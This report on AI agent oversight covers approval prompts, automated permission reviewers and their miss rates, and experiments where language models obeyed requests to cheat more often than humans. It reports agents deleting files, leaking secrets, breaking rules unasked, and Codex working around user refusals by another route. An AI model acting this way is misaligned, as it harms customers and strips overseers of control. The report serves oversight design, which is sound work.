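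Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a similar case, in which the approval prompt shows an ordinary build command but doesn't reveal that the build will secretly read the user's private login key. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deleted home directories and leaked passwords. Failures of the model contributed to 168 of them, and failures of the surrounding program, which decides what to block and when to ask for approval, contributed to 218. Some reports involved both. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. The collection can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

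Automated reviewers can also lack information about what the user wants. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with requests that left limits unstated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The benchmark's answer key permits only the user's own. Across such tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that the answer key didn't permit, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of the actions that the answer key permitted.

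These results don't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A human reviewer might have known the limit, but only from knowing the workplace. Using stronger models as reviewers did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. All three reviewers also blocked far fewer permitted actions.

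### Fewer and clearer prompts

Anthropic argued in February that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but independent evidence mostly supports it. The simplest alternative is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so a person reviews only the rest.

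The prompts that remain can also be more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see more information. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

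They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different prompt. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
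| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although it doubled the time per decision and made the work more demanding. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped further, since the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who has just approved 200 harmless commands. Even so, volunteers who saw the best prompt approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

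The shop's three $180 refunds pose the same problem as the invoice file. A clerk who sees "Refund $180?" each time could easily approve all three, but "This would bring today's refunds to this customer to $540" gives the clerk a reason to stop.

Letting people set rules in advance also reduces the number of prompts, but it did not help them block excessive actions in an experiment by Yan. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had to allow or deny every action individually, and approved 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven, to the participants, who approved 46% of the seven. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114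 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but the third group also blocked the least overall. Its members felt no less in control than the others.

### Approving the goal

People could approve a goal or plan at the start instead of each step. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they engage with them, though some probably rejected a plan only because they preferred another technical approach. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who had the three coding agents repeat 128 tasks each with the limits stated in the request. None of the agents proposed an action outside those limits in any of the 384 runs. However, the researchers derived the limits from the answer key, while a real user has to think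 of them beforehand.

Approving a goal would also make a refusal clearer. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing "don't do this" from "don't try to achieve this at all". For the shop, approving a goal would mean setting the refund policy once, including the daily limit per customer, and having a policy engine enforce it.

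### Undo, and review of what can't be undone

If people can reverse an action, they don't have to judge it in advance. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also records what each command did, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it before it became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and needed less input from the user.

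Undo can't make a secret private again once someone has read it, and leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the collection. Money is also hard to recover after it has left an account, but a delay can give someone time to stop the payment. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. The shop could hold its refunds until the evening, when a clerk would see three payments to the same customer together.

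Operators could require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. But Claude classified the actions from individual tool calls, and the figure is an average across very different jobs, about half of them in software. This approach also depends on sorting actions correctly. When Yan tested software that sorts tools by their consequences, a simulated ban on each kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

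A shop deciding which of its refund agent's actions a person should review has to consider the amount as well as reversibility, because nearly every useful thing the agent does is a payment. If five of the shop's 100 daily requests exceed $200, a clerk could spend several minutes on each, looking at the order, the customer's earlier refunds and any photographs. The policy engine would handle the other 95, and someone would have to check regularly that $200 was still the right limit.

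## Do rules and guardrails change what operators ask for?

How people have to instruct a machine affects how often they ask it to cheat. There is much less evidence that guardrails or legal duties change what they ask for. In the examples so far, the shop wanted its agent to obey the rules, and the model or the customer caused the trouble. But an operator may also want the agent to break a rule. The shop's owner could save money by having the agent refuse valid claims for faulty goods. A daily limit or an approval button would not prevent that, because the owner controls both.

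Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on people who could earn more if a machine or another person cheated for them. More than 8,000 people took part, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

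### Four ways to report a die roll

In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting a six every time paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups delegated the reports to a simple program, each instructing it in a different way.

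| Method | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each of the six numbers | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of example reports to train the program | The set with only true reports | About 50% |
| Turning a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | About 15% |

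In the first study, 597 people had to use the method they were assigned. The second study had 801 people, and those in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead, which about half did. Among those who delegated, the results were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program and never has to spell out a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6", even though misreporting is the only way to earn more. Deniability doesn't explain everything, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

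Some of the gap between methods comes from the scoring. A person who set the dial at random would choose the only honest setting one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed 15%. But random choices would put only 14% of people at the profit end, which at least a quarter of the group chose. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the programs' reported totals instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

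Most operators instruct their agents in ordinary language. The third study tested this by having 390 participants write instructions for a chatbot and for a human helper. By the participants' own account of what they wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%. The dial's 15% is therefore a poor estimate for operators who write out what the agent should do, though it may be closer for those who set a target and leave the method open.

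Participants didn't ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than they asked the human helper to. A fourth study, about tax, found a small difference. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human helper to declare 85.0%.

In a supplementary study, people who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Shops choose between vendors in a similar way, so an agent with a record of refusing many refunds might sell well because it seems willing to treat customers dishonestly.

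### Who carries out a dishonest instruction?

Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to human helpers and to language models. The helpers could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. In the tax study, participants earned income by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so under-declaring took money from a charity.

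Human helpers and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When instructions such as "please cheat for the maximum" asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task, compared with 42% and 26% for human helpers. The gap remained when models received instructions written for people and people received instructions written for models, so differences in wording did not cause it.

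Employees' ability to refuse instructions is a safeguard that automation can remove. A shop that wants 20 clerks to turn away valid claims has to find 20 people willing to do it, and any of them might object or tell a regulator. If one agent replaces them all, the owner needs only one model to comply.

However, Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which were all released before 2025, so their compliance rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Newer models differed widely in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that the choice of model now matters a great deal. But nobody told those agents to cheat, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about obedience to a dishonest operator. Differences between language models don't affect the results of the first two studies, because they measured what people requested, and the programs that carried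 out the requests were not language models.

### Six guardrails

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the four models refuse. They wrote three messages:

- **General:** a reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity.
- **Specific:** a reminder that reporting a die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty.
- **Prohibitive:** a statement that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

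Each message could go either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company writes and its users normally don't see) or at the end of the user's own message, which made six variants. All six are only text in a prompt, so none of them can block an action.

Without any of these messages, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three models with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly refused under all six variants. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under five of the variants, and became mostly honest only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. The models were more cautious about tax. In that task, any of the three messages made most reports honest when placed at the end of the user's text, except with Llama. The specific message had no detectable effect when placed in the system prompt.

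It is odd that the user's message was the better place, since developers generally intend the system prompt to have more influence. This may be because these messages also came last in the model's input, but the experiment can't separate the effect of coming last from the effect of being in the user's message.

The most effective variant is also the hardest to use widely, because somebody has to write a separate prohibition for each task, and a platform with thousands of operators can't foresee every dishonest request. Operators know their own tasks, but Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that a user is unlikely to ask for cheating and forbid it in the same message, so they added the text automatically. A vendor that sells only refund agents could probably do the same, because all its customers have similar duties under consumer law. This would be much harder for a general platform such as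 OpenClaw.

These tests measured what the models did with requests that people had already written. The participants never saw the guardrails, so the results don't show whether a warning or a refusal would have changed their minds. Some might have given up, and others might have reworded the request to sound innocent.

### Making the operator spell it out

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Suppose the shop's platform offers a slider from "generous" to "strict". The owner can move it towards "strict" and pay fewer refunds without deciding which customers will lose out. If the platform instead asks exactly when the agent may refuse a refund, the owner has to write "for cracked kettles after 14 days". Some owners will hesitate to write that down, and the written instruction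 could later be used as evidence against those who do.

Rules for a policy engine are meant to limit the agent, but they have the same side effect of requiring someone at the company to state what the agent may do. This extrapolates from the experiment, in which people wrote six simple rules about a die and a quarter of them still cheated.

Requiring explicit instructions for everything would defeat much of the purpose of an agent, which is to find its own way to a goal. Businesses can also meet most of their goals honestly. In the die-roll task, only a lie could increase the profit, but a shop can reduce refunds by packing its kettles better. A reasonable compromise would let the owner set a target but also require a list of things the agent must not do to reach it, starting with refusing refunds that the law requires. That list would also help because Li and colleagues found that agents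 with a target sometimes broke rules without anyone asking them to.

Köbis and colleagues also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, perhaps as the default. After trying both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would prefer to do it themselves next time. But a shop with 100 refund requests a day is unlikely to turn off its agent for that reason.

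### Do people who delegate to machines escape blame?

An operator may be more willing to let an agent do something objectionable if some of the blame will fall on the agent. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that fares had jumped at its larger rival, Lufthansa, which blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, responded that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can shift blame to machines.

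In 2019, 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was another participant for one group and, for the other, an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set a separate amount for each combination of choice and outcome.

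After a failure, people in the machine group gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm. In the human group, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, people who succeeded by delegating received about as much as those who succeeded on their own. Delegating to a machine therefore seemed to soften the reaction to failure without reducing the reward for success.

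This is weak evidence. The result for failures in the machine group was barely significant (p = 0.041), and it was one of four such comparisons. Feier and colleagues found a significant gap in one group but not in the other, which is less convincing than a direct test of whether the two gaps differ. The failures were also honest mistakes on a puzzle, not wrongdoing. Feier and colleagues call for replications in other settings.

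The participants didn't seem to exploit the leniency either. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but the difference wasn't significant. People who doubted their own answers were more likely to delegate, whichever kind of agent they had. Companies that manage their public image might notice the advantage sooner than the students did. If the leniency is real, public anger will restrain operators less than people who act for themselves, which strengthens the case for laws like Utah's and California's that rule out blaming the AI.

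### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried to influence operators by making them publish information. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers who use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

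The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on lawsuits, embarrassment and applicants' choices to deter employers from doing so.

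For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

An employer without an audit has not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score, which an outsider can't observe. The researchers call this "null compliance": a missing audit could mean a breach, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Of the 26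 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Later searches didn't find many more audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. Such software often includes automated screening, but not always of a kind the law covers.

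The published results look suspiciously good. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit but didn't publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reason is unknown, but companies have a motive to hide bad results, because rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. Gerchick and colleagues add that many applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing from the data, and that tools that appear to meet the 0.8 standard could often fail it if those people were counted.

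The law did change some employers' behaviour in a way that counting audits doesn't show. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, since nobody requires a bias audit of human recruiters.

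### What the state comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In 2024 a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the department had received none. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

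The comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

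The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 had appeared in published lists of companies with audits, so they had visibly tried to comply, and the finding doesn't show how many other employers ignored the law.

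The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better training and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The largest gap in enforcement therefore remains, because applicants have little basis for a complaint when an employer publishes nothing.

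The city has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. It also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The low compliance figures all predate this change, so they are better evidence about a weakly enforced disclosure law than about disclosure laws in general.

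### How far this applies to agents

An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under Local Law 144. A refund agent would not, but a law for operators of agents could easily repeat Local Law 144's mistake of letting each operator decide whether it is covered, based on facts that outsiders can't see. This would happen if the law's duties depended on how much autonomy an agent has or how much weight staff give to its advice. Approval buttons would make the problem worse, because a company could point to the employee who approves every decision, even if that employee seldom reads the requests. A public register of agents, or a duty to explain why an agent is exempt, would at least make it easier to tell why an operator had disclosed nothing.

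Complaints should work better for refunds than for hiring. The owner of the cracked kettle knows that the shop refused a refund, can look up the law and has a photograph. A rejected applicant usually knows none of the equivalent facts. But a single customer can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction that it applies to everyone.

The experiments are harder to apply because participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and there was no boss, customer or risk of a fine. A shop owner has more to gain from cheating and much more to lose. Other researchers have found that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and dishonest sales practices, but the percentages are still unlikely to carry over to businesses. The finding that vaguer instructions lead to more cheating is more likely to carry over, although the comparison between rules,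 examples and goals comes from that one game.

An agent platform could test this on real operators. When shops sign up, it could randomly show some of them a set-up page that asks only for a target, and others a page that also asks on what grounds the agent may refuse a request. Lawyers who didn't know which page each shop had used could then check how many of the agents refused refunds to customers who were legally entitled to them.

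## How can outsiders tell what an agent did, and for whom?

Outsiders usually can't tell yet. A customer, website or regulator dealing with an agent often can't find out who runs it, what its limits are or what it did elsewhere. The operator may have detailed records but can choose what to show. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them while they run, and keeping logs for later inspection. Engineers have since built parts of all three, mostly for use within one company.

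### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which agent it is and who is responsible for it. The designer has to decide which outputs include the identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. The shop's refund agent could attach one to every payment request but not to every order lookup. The bank might see a unique code for the agent, while the customer sees only a notice that an AI wrote the message. The code could also link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, past test results and the companies involved.

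In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, because two copies of the same software can have different users and instructions. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that make payments or contact people, and the refund agent does both.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, and can pause or stop it. It doesn't require anyone to store a record of the activity, which matters to businesses that don't want a supplier to keep their data. But it can catch only what software recognises immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending cap. A monitor that covers many agents can also detect patterns that don't show up in any single agent's activity, such as hundreds of agents moving money at once. Operators already use policy engines and automated reviewers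 for this, but outsiders learn nothing from them unless the operator shares the results.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can investigate later. They are better suited to slow harms, such as a hiring agent's bias that becomes obvious only after several years. The payment company can keep its own log of the shop's refunds, so an investigator can compare two records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own work automatically, an advantage over human employees, but that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Anthropic had full records of the false murder tip in Philadelphia but took 72 days to find it.

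A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what a useful identifier would need. One requirement is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Passers-by can't read the keeper's name from the plate, and a trusted intermediary could similarly hold an operator's identity and release it only for a legal claim. Existing technology does this poorly. Several people can share an internet address, and a login token works with only one service, so it can't connect an agent's actions on different websites.

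An identifier can also include certificates, for example that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from certification.

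### What 30 agents disclose

The best evidence on how much of this exists is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal through at least three tool calls, be able to change its environment, and cope with vague instructions. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills.

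Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, using only public information. Each researcher handled particular fields for all the agents to keep the coding consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

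One scale of agent autonomy is based on the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1 (L1), and becomes a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
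| Business platforms | 13 | L1–L2 during set-up, often L3–L5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. A company with an empty field may have done testing, but a customer or regulator couldn't find out from public sources. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just its model, for only four of those.

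Few agents identified themselves reliably to websites. Seven of the 30 had a stable, published user-agent string (the text that identifies software to a website) and a published range of internet addresses, so a site could check one against the other. Six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the operator, so the shop would have to tell its customers.

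Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. OpenAI's software uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each request, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, so it proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, which a user-agent string can't do because anyone can copy it. The signature doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent.

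In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a bot that copies content. The Index's figures describe the end of 2025, and some developers have probably improved since. It covers 30 agents and leaves out OpenClaw and specialised agents.

### How a person proves that an agent acts for them

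An agent often signs in with its user's own credentials, so the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes this partly to OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving apps access to a person's data, such as their calendar. OAuth was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and gives access directly to one app. Developers who use it unchanged for agents may let the agent reuse the person's access token.

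*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, so that a service can check that its visitor is an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has authorised. If the owner of the cracked kettle sent her own AI assistant to claim the refund, for example, the service handling the claim could check that the assistant represented her and that she had authorised it to make the claim.

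1. She signs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people's logins. The provider issues an ID token, a signed piece of data about her.
2. She registers the assistant with the provider, which gives it a separate agent-ID token. The assistant's vendor could do this automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and sets limits and an expiry time.
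4. The assistant presents the tokens to the shop along with its request.
5. The shop checks the signatures and asks the provider whether the tokens are genuine. It also checks that the delegation is still in force and that the request is within the limits.

Her delegation token might contain the following:

```
from:       hash of the customer's ID token
to:         hash of the assistant's agent-ID token
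may:        claim a refund on order 5520, up to $45,
            to the card that paid for it
expires:    Friday, 18:00
revocation: address where the shop can check for cancellation
signature:  the customer's
```

If a malicious web page tricks the assistant into asking for payment to another card, the shop can refuse, even though the request comes from the customer's own assistant. If the assistant used a shared password instead, the shop would not know the customer's limits. But the customer depends on the shop to enforce those limits, and a careless shop might check only her name.

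Most people won't write limits in this form. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn ordinary instructions into structured permissions for the person to review, but this approach has the same weakness as AI-written rules for a policy engine. They recommend focusing on which accounts, files and services the agent may use, because those are easier to list than every task it might attempt.

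The tokens also don't show whether a claim is honest. A customer with a valid login and a registered assistant can still ask for $540 that the shop doesn't owe. But the shop would know that all three requests came from one person, which it needs to know to apply its daily limit. The customer needs proof that the agent asking for her order details belongs to the shop, so the shop's agent should have a credential too.

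### When one agent delegates to another

The assistant might pass some of the work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers a chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. At the shop, the refund agent (A) could ask a courier's agent (B) whether the kettle broke in transit, and the courier's agent could send the customer's photograph to an image-analysis agent (C).

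Each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. The refund agent can read orders and pay refunds, but the courier's agent needs only the tracking number and the photograph, and the image-analysis agent needs only the photograph. In symbols:

```
permissions(C) ⊆ permissions(B) ⊆ permissions(A)
```

An attacker who takes over the image-analysis agent can therefore access a picture of a kettle but not the shop's money. If the courier's agent behaves suspiciously, the system should cancel its credential and every credential derived from it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, similarly requires a service to check the entire chain and forbids any link from granting more than the agent above it had.

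Evidence passes back in the opposite direction. The refund agent has no agreement with the image-analysis agent and may not know it exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the courier's agent check the analysis and sign a statement that it did so. The refund agent would then check both that statement and the courier's own work. Responsibility would follow the same route, so the shop would complain to the courier, which would complain to its supplier. The arrangement depends on how well the courier's agent checks, so they propose that a third party certify its monitoring. The example of TRUSTe is a reason to be cautious about such certification.

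Narrower permissions might not have stopped the $540 loss. Suppose the refund agent may pay one customer at most $200 a day and hands the work to three sub-agents, each with its own $200 limit. No sub-agent has more authority than the refund agent, so every link passes the check, but together they can pay the customer $600 a day. To prevent this, the refund agent would have to divide its $200 among them, or all three would have to share a single $200 limit.

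Long chains of agents can also spread misunderstandings. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, without checking whether it still makes sense. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person, although this would bring back some of the approval prompts that people tend to click through.

A more basic obstacle is the industry's lack of a standard format for recording a chain of delegation. *AI Identity* reports that an American government project and industry guidance both describe this gap as blocking companies from adopting agents. Without a common format, the shop might be unable to read a chain that starts with another company's assistant.

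### Standards in progress

That government project is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance that American organisations often follow voluntarily. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader programme, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which is meant to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

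The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out NIST's plan for a practical guide. They intend to adapt existing standards where possible. Candidates include OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, which already uses OAuth to authorise access. They also ask the public basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation.

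The project will start with agents inside companies and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. This is sensible because a company can control both its agents and the systems they use. But it postpones the case of the kettle owner's assistant, where the shop must judge an agent it has never dealt with.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the plan drew over 600 formal responses. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These matter here because a thief with a usable delegation token could pose as the agent until the token expired or its owner cancelled it. NIST also began a series of articles on agent identity in August. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026)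 followed in late October with design principles.

Companies are meanwhile building their own systems. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on a running agent with optional monitoring by hardware. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports work on agent verification and human approval by several organisations, including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards. These efforts could easily produce several kinds of ID that don't work together. In *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026), the official Doug Cossa describes this problem within the American government, which he says has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's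 identity.

### A log of the three refunds

Credentials can show who sent an agent, but an outsider also needs a record of what it did. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The hash chain, a long-established technique, partly solves this problem.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

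```
hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))
```

The log would look like this under the shop's original rule, which checks only whether each refund is at most $200. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

```
no.  time   customer  action       rule check   previous  hash
1    10:02  381       refund $180  allowed      0000      7c1e
2    10:06  381       refund $180  allowed      7c1e      b40a
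3    10:11  381       refund $180  allowed      b40a      e95d
```

Suppose an employee later changes the second refund to $18 to hide part of the loss. The hash of entry 2 changes from b40a to, say, 31f6, which no longer matches the "previous" value in entry 3. The employee can update that value and recalculate the last hash, which might become 52d7. The shop's log is now consistent, and an auditor who sees only this copy won't detect the change.

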